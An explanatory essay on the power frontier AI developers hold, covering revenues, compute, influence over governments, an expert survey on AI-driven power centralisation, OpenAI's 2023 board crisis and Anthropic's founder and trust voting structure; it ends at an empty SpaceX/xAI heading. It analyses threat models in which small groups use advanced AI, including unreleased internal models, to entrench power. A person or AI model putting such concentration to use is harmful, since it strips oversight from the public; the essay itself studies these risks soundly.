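# The power AI developers hold before they use their most advanced systems

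## What power AI developers hold before they use their strongest systems

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability. There are only a few. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; and SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that also owns xAI and its model Grok. These companies are already powerful, though most of the worry about them concerns what they might do with a system much stronger than anything on sale today. They have large and fast-growing revenues, long contracts for computing power, government customers and roughly a billion users. They would keep most of that for some time even if their next models were disappointing.

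A developer's power raises three separate questions that people tend to run together: what the developer has, whom it can influence by having it, and who inside the company decides. A rich company may fail to influence any regulator, while a ministry may depend heavily on a supplier whose managers never think to ask for anything in return. It also matters whether thousands of shareholders or only seven people have a say in how a company uses its money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, describes a single share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, alongside a trust that elects most of the board.

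In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants even when others resist, a definition they adapt from the sociologist Max Weber. They split the danger into three steps: AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses it to disempower most people, and the new order becomes too entrenched to reverse. This sequence begins when AI gives somebody new power, but the leading AI companies already hold some power before that point, and this existing power needs a separate name.

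A developer's starting advantage is what it has before it uses advanced AI to add to its own power: money, staff, users, contracts, political access and compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run models). Augmentation is the additional power it gains by using advanced AI itself. Narrow ends are aims that a small group chooses and that serve that group, such as profit, political office or its own doctrine. "Narrow" describes who benefits, not the size of the task.

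An ordinary business can illustrate all of this. Suppose a haulier owns forty of the fifty lorries in a valley, and every shopkeeper calls him first. That is a starting advantage. He then buys dispatch software that none of his rivals can get and uses it to take the trade of the other ten lorries, which is augmentation. If he then stops delivering to shops whose owners oppose his brother's campaign for mayor, he is using his lorries for narrow ends, which he could have done before he bought the software.

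It helps to separate the power developers already hold from the power they could gain by using their strongest systems, because the evidence and the remedies differ. Accountants can check revenue and lawyers can read contracts, but most statements about power gained through use are forecasts. A competition authority can block a merger, or a legislature can cap donations, without understanding how a model works. Limiting the power gained through use requires deciding who may run a strong model and under whose supervision.

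Starting advantage and augmentation feed each other. If a university department and a company with vast data centres had the same model, only the company could run a great many copies at once. The two are also hard to separate, since developers earn today's revenue by selling AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to turn starting advantage into augmentation. He takes Anthropic's core business plan to be "closing the loop", or having AI systems improve AI systems, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

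### Money, compute and a head start

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine, because it had to publish them to list its shares in November 2026. It took in $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). It took in about $17 billion more in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). In the listing on 19 November, investors paid roughly $81 billion for about 980 million shares at $83 each. The price reached $114.99 that day, which briefly put the company's value above $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It closed at just over $97, which implies a value of roughly $1.7 trillion. Even before the listing, by Mowshowitz's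 count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it on hand.

OpenAI remains private, so its figures come from leaks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story, cites a person familiar with the matter who put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, nearly three times the figure a year earlier. OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, had completed an initial $11 billion of that round, and had postponed its own listing until 2027. The two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past, so the exact gap between their figures means little. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) later put annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, and quarterly performance nearly 20% below the company's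 own projections.

SpaceX listed in June 2026 and raised $75 billion according to CBS News, or $86 billion according to The Straits Times. If the higher figure is right, Anthropic's listing would not be the record that most reports call it. Google, by contrast, pays for its models out of its established advertising and cloud computing business, so its AI work has no separate market price, though its parent company, Alphabet, has also gone to the public markets for more money.

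Compute is more concentrated than revenue. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Google is the only one of these three cloud companies that also makes one of the models named above. Anthropic depends heavily on capacity that other companies own, so its share of the world's compute depends largely on contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's plans to set up its own data centres.

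A developer's lead in capability is harder to value. Part of this lead is over the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. While a developer is ahead of those models, customers who want the strongest system have to accept its terms or those of one of its few peers. The developer also has a lead over its own customers, because it has to train and test a model before releasing it. During that time, its staff can use an internal model that no customer can. The company decides how long this period lasts, unless a government intervenes. Whether such a lead tends to grow or fade is a separate dispute about the speed of AI research.

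### From resources to influence

Money alone does not give a developer influence over others. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) writes about human rights in the European Union and does not treat corporate size as wrong in itself. He argues that market power can become a form of private governance, and that the risk to people's rights is greatest when four conditions coincide: people need the service to take part in economic or social life, they cannot easily replace the provider, the provider's decisions are opaque, and no effective review exists. These conditions apply to a government department about as well as to a citizen, and they are useful for checking each route by which a developer might turn its resources into influence.

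The most direct way for a developer to gain power is to supply the state. A developer that sells models to ministries and armed forces becomes part of their daily work, as staff learn its tools and technicians build other systems around them. Stead and Hobbs worry that anyone who controls the AI infrastructure that governments depend on could dictate terms and resist oversight. A large contract doesn't prove that a developer has this power. A very large customer may well have more power over its supplier than the supplier has over it, and an agency that changes supplier in two weeks and carries on was never under much influence. Better evidence would be a government that had no substitute ready and so accepted a condition it had openly rejected, or one that tried to switch and needed a year.

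Developers also help shape the rules that bind them. Officials who regulate AI need technical knowledge, much of which the companies hold, so they ask the companies for it. Counting meetings or lobbyists measures how hard a company tries to influence the rules, but not whether it succeeds. Evidence of influence would be a clause from a company's submission that appears in the final rules despite contradicting the officials' earlier draft, or a requirement that stays in law while the agency quietly stops enforcing it. Even then, the officials may have changed their minds for good reasons. The best available baseline is probably what they said before the company approached them.

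Political donations are easy to add up, but their influence is hard to measure because donors tend to back candidates who already agree with them and would have won anyway. To find influence, a researcher would compare similar contests with and without the money, or look for legislators who changed a vote or dropped a bill after the spending began. Developers' wealth can also give them influence when they spend nothing. A tenth of one per cent of the cash Anthropic had before its listing is $131 million, and a company with that much to spare can make a believable threat to spend it. If the threat deters a legislator from drafting a bill, researchers have no changed vote or dropped bill to study.

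Control over what users read is the form of power with the fewest precedents. Editors and search companies have long chosen what people see, but a chatbot composes the answer itself, for one reader at a time, and no outsider sees all the answers. Stead and Hobbs list censorship, persuasion and the curation of information among the ways control over such a channel could shape what a population believes. Marciniak adds that a provider can use its terms of service to decide what content is acceptable and whose account stays open. A user count measures reach, but showing influence would require evidence that a company had deliberately changed how its model answers on some contested matter, and that readers' opinions or votes had moved as a result. Researchers can test whether opinions move by giving randomly chosen readers differently tuned versions of a model and asking them afterwards what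 they think. An accidental slant would also be worth finding, though it would not show that anyone was using the channel for their own ends.

### What 272 experts expect

Specialists in AI risk rank the concentration of power among their greatest concerns. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds where participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and may then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only those of the 24 risks they had relevant knowledge of. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths,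 more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democratic norms.

Saeri and colleagues define power centralisation as an AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful AI systems, which leads to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. The experts gave it a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5, which ranked it fourth, just behind dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks, all at 3.49. They put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 18% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) if governments and companies carry on as they are. When all participants were asked to pick their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

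The experts also rated a scenario in which governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against the risks. In that scenario, the probability of catastrophe from power centralisation falls to 11%. For competitive dynamics, the danger that developers racing one another release unsafe systems, it falls much further, from 16.6% to 7%. One participant explained why the risk from power centralisation is harder to reduce: "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits". This is a fairly good argument, because developers start with an advantage and technical safeguards on a model don't change who owns it.

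The 18% covers more than the chance that a developer seizes control. The definition includes states as well as companies and ties concentrated power to unequal benefits, so two experts could give the same number while one pictured a coup and the other a very unequal economy. It also concerns AI-driven concentration, which has more to do with augmentation than with the advantage developers hold now. The respondents were not a neutral sample. Some nominated themselves, 79% came from Europe or North America, and they rated risks in their own specialisms, about which they may be especially alarmed. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and add that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record do. They also found sharper disagreement about power centralisation than about risks such as cybercrime, where experts can draw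 on past cases. Power centralisation's place among the leading risks seems reasonably solid, but the percentage is a rough record of what these respondents believed in late 2025.

### Whether developers are weaker than they look

This arguably overstates the developers' position. They compete hard, make little or no profit, and depend on other companies for chips and data centres. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to enormous cloud contracts, while its customers can leave whenever they like. A company in that position might seem too busy trying to survive to force states to do what it wants.

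Competition limits what any single developer can demand, because no developer can count on its rank for long and a government that dislikes one supplier's terms can at least talk to another. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47% in the third, amid pressure from OpenAI and from cheaper models, many of them Chinese. OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic by some measures earlier in the year and won ground back partly through what The Straits Times calls "aggressive price cuts". Competition does much less to limit what developers can obtain jointly where their interests agree, such as light regulation or cheap electricity. Marciniak also points out that several competing models may run on the same cloud or the same make of chip, so a customer who changes model may still depend on the same cloud provider or chipmaker.

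Anthropic's losses, at least, are less serious than they look. The company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but Mowshowitz attributes about $80 billion of that to revaluing notes held by investors after Anthropic's own value rose. Similar non-cash charges made up most of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter. The operating loss that quarter was $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, or about 3%. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as a swing back into loss, while Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of plus 11% for the same months. The margin can fairly be called thin, but whether it is positive depends on which costs one counts. OpenAI's position is worse, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's judgement that the company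 "remains far off from profitability".

However, a developer's influence in the near term depends more on its cash than on its profit. Lobbyists, campaigns and cut-price government contracts all cost money, and investors have supplied plenty of it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but investors paid $81 billion for Anthropic's shares that same week, which supports his claim. Thin margins will matter a great deal if investors become less willing to buy shares, but until then they do little to restrain a developer.

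The sceptics' strongest argument is that developers depend on their suppliers. Reporters give different totals for Anthropic's obligations because they count different things and the company kept signing contracts. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports $518 billion of compute that Anthropic largely cannot cancel. The amended filing of 2 November gives the largest figure, about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing power. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's annual rate of $68 billion.

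Anthropic can pay the $70 billion due before September 2027, which is roughly one year's revenue at the current pace and a little over half of the cash it had before it listed. After that, it has to keep growing fast or renegotiate with its suppliers, one of which, Google, is also a direct rival. A supplier in that position could in principle restrain a developer that behaved badly by refusing it capacity, but it could equally use that power for its own benefit.

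Dependence on other companies makes Anthropic, and probably OpenAI, weaker than their valuations suggest, but it doesn't mean that power is widely spread. Nvidia, TSMC and the big cloud companies have what the developers lack, and the experts in the Delphi study judged providers of AI infrastructure the least vulnerable of all the groups they rated. Google is in the strongest position of the companies compared, since it both trains a frontier model and owns the data centres.

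A crash might not reduce developers' power either. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares the AI boom with the railroad boom and warns that a bust could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Politicians would also find it hard not to intervene. Stan reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in October to warn that the listing could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. If she is right, a developer in serious trouble would also be a problem for pension funds and banks, and a government could have a reason to protect the developer in order to protect them.

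## OpenAI and Anthropic: boards meant to restrain the people in charge

The person who runs a frontier developer has a large say in how its money, contracts and strongest models are used. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to keep one person, or a few, from having sole control. Each put the company under a body whose members were not supposed to get rich from it, a charity's board at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic. OpenAI's board used its power against the chief executive once, firing him in November 2023, but he was reinstated within five days. Anthropic's trustees have had no such public fight, so the evidence about their power comes mostly from documents.

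Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they feared that Google would be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. By the summer of 2017 they had concluded that donations would never pay for enough computing power, and they began to negotiate over a commercial company. Musk, the largest donor, wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive.

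On 20 September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman for himself and Greg Brockman, another co-founder. He told Musk that the proposed structure gave Musk "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want that control, but Sutskever thought the negotiations had shown how much control mattered to him. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so it made little sense to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator if he chose. He had doubts about Altman too, and asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals. Musk replied that he had had enough, and he left the board the following February.

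The emails became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Their writers were bargaining over shares and titles, so each had a reason to describe the others as hungry for power. But the emails still show that the people closest to the work saw control by one man as a real possibility, even when OpenAI had no product to sell.

OpenAI created its commercial subsidiary in 2019 and put the charity's board in charge of it. The directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive by a simple majority, without asking any investor. Microsoft, which later committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board. OpenAI capped what investors could earn and advised them to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation". The directors would also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover systems beyond that point. Few large technology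 companies, if any, have had directors with more formal power over the chief executive and investors.

### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members that autumn: Altman, Brockman (who chaired it), Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever had sent the outsiders a long memo in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying. He and the three outsiders made up a majority of the board.

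On Friday 17 November they told Altman on a video call that they had dismissed him, and they removed Brockman as chairman. Their public statement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them but gave no example. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) returns to that phrase three years later. Microsoft heard the news minutes before everyone else. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned that evening.

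On Saturday investors and senior staff demanded an explanation and Altman's return. The directors offered no details. OpenAI's chief operating officer told employees the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, but the sale was now in doubt.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, using a visitor's badge. That weekend the directors also asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about a merger that would have put him in charge, and he declined. They then replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late on Sunday night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new research group.

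By Monday more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had threatened in a signed letter to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever also signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to keep his seat. Stokel-Walker describes Altman back at work, wearing an all-access pass, as most of the people who had removed him were leaving.

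Altman returned without a court overturning his dismissal. A law firm that later reviewed the affair for the new board found that the old board had acted within its discretion, that trust between the directors and Altman had broken down, and that his conduct had not required his removal. The directors had the right to dismiss him but could not make anyone work for his replacement. Microsoft was offering the employees jobs, so they risked little by threatening to leave, and many stood to lose a great deal of money if the share sale collapsed. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers it ran on, so it could credibly offer to rebuild the company within Microsoft. The other investors had no vote, but they could make clear that they would put their money wherever Altman went.

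The directors made this worse for themselves by having no successor whom the staff would accept and by refusing to explain the decision, which gave employees no reason to take their side. Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute the exact dynamics of those days. The board lost despite holding every legal right it needed, but one with published evidence and a popular deputy might have won, so the case doesn't show that no board can ever dismiss a founder.

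### OpenAI since the restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the charity give up control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both officials supervise charities in their states and could have gone to court to stop the change. OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests, and the cap on investors' returns was removed. After the restructuring, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft held about 27%.

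OpenAI's foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove any of them. Under conditions set by two attorneys general, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they deal with safety and security. A safety committee of the foundation can order precautions, including stopping a model's release, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

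The new arrangement is stronger than the 2023 one in one respect, since elected officials outside the company now have a written agreement to enforce. But when the restructuring took effect, the people meant to supervise the company's board were still largely supervising themselves, because nearly every director of the foundation, including Altman, was also a director of the company. The attorneys general gave the foundation a year to find at least two directors who would serve only there. The committee's strongest sanction is to stop a release, which is of little use against a model the company only intends to use internally.

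Musk sued to undo the change. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, and he argued that Altman and Brockman had used money meant for a charity to build a business. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, so the court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity's purpose. The 2017 email and his majority of the votes at SpaceX make Musk an awkward advocate for the view that no one person should control advanced AI, but the same time limit would have applied to any other donor.

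That leaves the agreement with the attorneys general as the main outside restraint, and OpenAI may one day want to loosen it. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the officials to modify the agreement should its structure make it harder to sell shares at a good price. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, which postpones the test of whether it will ask. Outsiders therefore have no prospectus in which to check how OpenAI distributes its votes, as they now can with Anthropic.

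### Anthropic's five classes of share

Most of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI before they started the company in 2021. In September 2023, two months before Altman's dismissal, they set out their answer to the problem of control, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic presented it as an independent body of five people with no financial stake, who would choose more of the directors over time until they selected a majority. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an article by the trust's designers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called it "a kind of modest experiment". The designers also let stockholders override the trustees if a large enough supermajority agreed, and planned to raise the required supermajority as the technology grew more powerful.

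For its November 2026 listing, Anthropic added a controlling vote for the founders, which was not in the original plan. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked existing shareholders to approve it. The October 2026 prospectus sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
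|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders for their own stakes | One vote a share on general matters, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T | One share, held by the trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |
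| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

General matters include mergers, shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's statement that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of these matters. According to Anthropic's closing announcement (2026), the public ended up with 1.127 billion Class A shares, which is roughly a fifteenth of the company. Even if it had bought ten times as many, it would have had at most 49.9% of the vote, because new Class A shares do not dilute the founders' share of the vote.

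The largest outside owners have even less formal say. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon had 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% after the listing. Both hold Class N shares, as do the seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, that bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public one.

Seven people decide by majority how to vote the Class F share: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of them therefore control it. Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and often appears in lists of its founders, but he has no part in the vote. The company told Dina that it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

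If the founders cannot produce a majority, their votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one of the seven founders has left, the other six split evenly over a merger, and 70% of the Class A votes favour it. Then 70% of the founders' votes also count in favour, and the merger passes. Since a split among the founders lets the other shareholders decide, the founders have a strong reason to settle their disagreements in private.

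The Class F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of its seven members for 90 days. Until then it keeps its 50.1% of the general vote, however many members have left. Deciding how to vote the share takes four people when there are seven members, three when there are five, and two when there are three. In the last years of the arrangement, two people could therefore control a majority of the general vote in one of the most valuable companies in the world.

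The founders would not need to own much of Anthropic to control it. According to Lichtenberg, each has about 240 million Class A shares, or about 1.4% of the company, worth $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that equity. The pledge weakens the financial motive to misuse the company but does not reduce the founders' control, because a founder can give away as much as 98% and still take part in the controlling vote. If four founders each gave away that much, they would together own about 0.1% of Anthropic and still decide every general vote. Giving shares away also does not always mean giving up their votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found in the papers filed with the prospectus that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

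### The trust's hold on the board

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust fills four, and the general vote, which the founders control, fills the other three. The founders were less secure before the listing. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, in early October 2026 holders of common shares elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. The listing in effect gave the founders control of the investors' seat.

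The trustees appoint one another by majority vote for one-year terms, which can be renewed indefinitely. When Anthropic filed the final prospectus, four trustees were serving and one seat was empty. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety among the trust's fields of expertise, but Mowshowitz describes the membership as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, since one would trust these people to notice a fraud or a conflict of interest, but it is less obvious that they would spot a dangerous training run.

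The trustees also have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, according to the prospectus as reported in Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They act through the directors they choose and the advice they give. They must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, which Nasdaq's rules allow because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL. The notice requirement doesn't give the committee a veto, but it means a founder learns in advance who will join the body that supervises the founders.

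It is less clear who can end the trust. According to a Harvard paper that Fortune described in June 2026, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it. loops found no such power in the charter as it stood in early October and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. On that reading, outside investors have much less power over the trust than in the 2023 design, and the people it is meant to watch have more.

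### Three decisions at Anthropic

The rules are easier to judge when one counts the people whom a particular decision requires.

The board can dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. With all seven seats filled, this takes four votes, and the trust chooses four directors. If those four refused to act, the trustees could remove them and appoint others. Assuming that the trustees decide this by majority, as they do when they appoint a fellow trustee, three votes are enough whether four or five trustees are serving. Dismissing Amodei could therefore take as few as seven people, three trustees and four directors. The founders' share could not stop it, because it carries no vote on the directors the trust chooses.

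The margin is thin, though. One of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval, according to Zinner, and the trust had only three directors in place in early October because Jay Kreps had resigned in May. A vote to dismiss the chief executive could therefore have tied three to three. The charter at the time let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, which he surely would in a vote on his own job. But a tied motion fails anyway, so one vacancy could be enough to keep him in his job. Even if he were dismissed, Amodei would still be one of the seven founders, and if Mowshowitz is right, four of them could ask the employees to help overrule the trust.

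The founders and the trust can each block changes to the charter, at least until the founders and employees combine. Under Delaware law, the board must propose an ordinary amendment and holders of a majority of the voting power must then approve it. The founders have 50.1%, so any four of them can pass or defeat whatever the board proposes, and public shareholders can do neither while the founders agree. But the founders fill only three seats on the board, so they need at least one of the trust's four directors to propose an amendment, and those four can block one together. Since both Amodeis are directors as well as founders, the smallest group that could carry an amendment is six people: the Amodeis, two more founders, the third director elected by the general vote and one director chosen by the trust. Delaware law also gives a class of shares its own vote on changes that would damage that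 class's rights, and before the listing nobody could convert the trust's shares into ordinary ones without its consent.

Keeping a new model for internal use requires no vote of shareholders or trustees, and probably none of the board. The chief executive can decide it alone by leaving the model off the release schedule. Four directors could order him to release the model or stop using it, provided they knew about it. The trustees could not give that order and would have to replace directors until the board gave it. The founders' 50.1% gives them no say in this decision, because shareholders do not vote on products.

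The directors most likely to hear of such a model are those on the board's safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both chosen by the trust. The charter that loops examined also obliged Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. On a natural reading, that rule would not apply to a model the company kept to itself.

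Fewer people are needed as the decision gets closer to augmentation. It takes six people to change the charter and perhaps seven to remove the chief executive, but only one to decide that the company alone will use its strongest system. Managers everywhere decide what to sell and when, but this authority matters more at a frontier developer because the unreleased product could itself be a source of power, and nobody designed ordinary company law for such products.

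### For and against control by the founders

Anthropic defends the founders' extra votes mainly as protection from outside shareholders. People familiar with the plan described the same purpose to The Information, in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so without extra votes he and his colleagues would have had little voting power. If they wanted to hold back a profitable model for six months because its safety tests looked bad, shareholders who had just paid $83 a share might object. In an ordinary company those shareholders could replace directors until the board released the model, but at Anthropic they can't.

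Founder control is also common and hasn't obviously hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The extra votes may not have caused the higher returns, because founders of very promising companies are probably the ones who can insist on them. Returns also don't measure whether the founders served anyone beyond the shareholders.

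The founders' votes protect them from being replaced but do much less to protect a slow and careful schedule, because investors can put pressure on a company without voting. Anthropic must keep growing to pay its suppliers. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, so a founder who delayed a model could miss a target and lose the money. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights over financing and unpaid rent that their shares do not, though he adds that this doesn't show anyone has used those rights to apply pressure.

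The case against starts with how few people are involved. Any four of seven colleagues, two of them brother and sister, control the general vote, and no outsider can veto what they and the board agree on. Anthropic justifies the choice by describing the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Perhaps they are, and the pledges to give away most of their wealth count in their favour. But Sutskever objected in 2017 that nobody should build a structure that works only if the person at the top turns out well, when other structures are available, and his objection did not depend on Musk being a bad man.

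Giving the founders extra votes guards against shareholders who want quick profit, but not against the problem that worried him, which is founders who come to use advanced AI for narrow ends of their own. It may even make that easier, since it weakens other owners who could have objected. Only the trust is there to prevent it. OpenAI at least has to answer to two attorneys general under a written agreement. The nearest equivalent at Anthropic is a rule of Delaware law that lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance profit with the public purpose, provided the shareholders together own at least $2 million of stock. Many investors could meet that threshold, but winning would be harder because judges give directors wide latitude over how they strike the balance.

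Anthropic has planned for the founders' departure. KSL reports that once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so that no buyer can replace all the directors at once. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The outside check would then be strongest, but that could be decades from now and long after the period when an advantage in AI might matter most.

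### What a right on paper needs

Anthropic's trustees could end up like OpenAI's directors on that Friday in 2023, with a valid decision that nobody is willing to carry out. They have some advantages over those directors. The rules were public before any dispute began, trustees who serve year after year have time to line up a successor and prepare an explanation, and the big outside shareholders have no votes to use against them. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put growing pressure on the structure. Some of that pressure would reach the trustees within the first hour, because the share price would start falling as soon as the news was out, and every employee who owns stock could see it.

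In November 2023, OpenAI's employees reversed the board's decision by threatening to leave, although no document gave them the power to do so. At Anthropic, if Mowshowitz reads the prospectus correctly, employees who sided with the founders could legally overrule the trust by vote. Whether this is a flaw depends on why the staff rebel. Several thousand people with inside knowledge might well judge a chief executive better than four eminent trustees who meet from time to time, and employees could also refuse to help a leader who wanted to use a model against the public. But OpenAI's employees in 2023 had a strong financial interest in the outcome and had heard almost nothing of the case against Altman.

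The employees' power also rests on the company's need for them. The threat to leave OpenAI worked because OpenAI could not improve its models without the people who built them, and Microsoft was glad to hire those people. If Anthropic succeeds in handing more of its research to AI systems, a mass resignation will hurt the leadership less each year. The employees' refusal, the one restraint that proved decisive in 2023, will then weaken as the models become more useful to anyone who wants to misuse them. The trustees would still have the right to choose four directors under the charter. To make use of it, they would need to know what the company was doing with its internal models, and the company would still have to need the agreement of enough employees to do it.

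## SpaceX and xAI: one owner of satellites, a social network and an AI model

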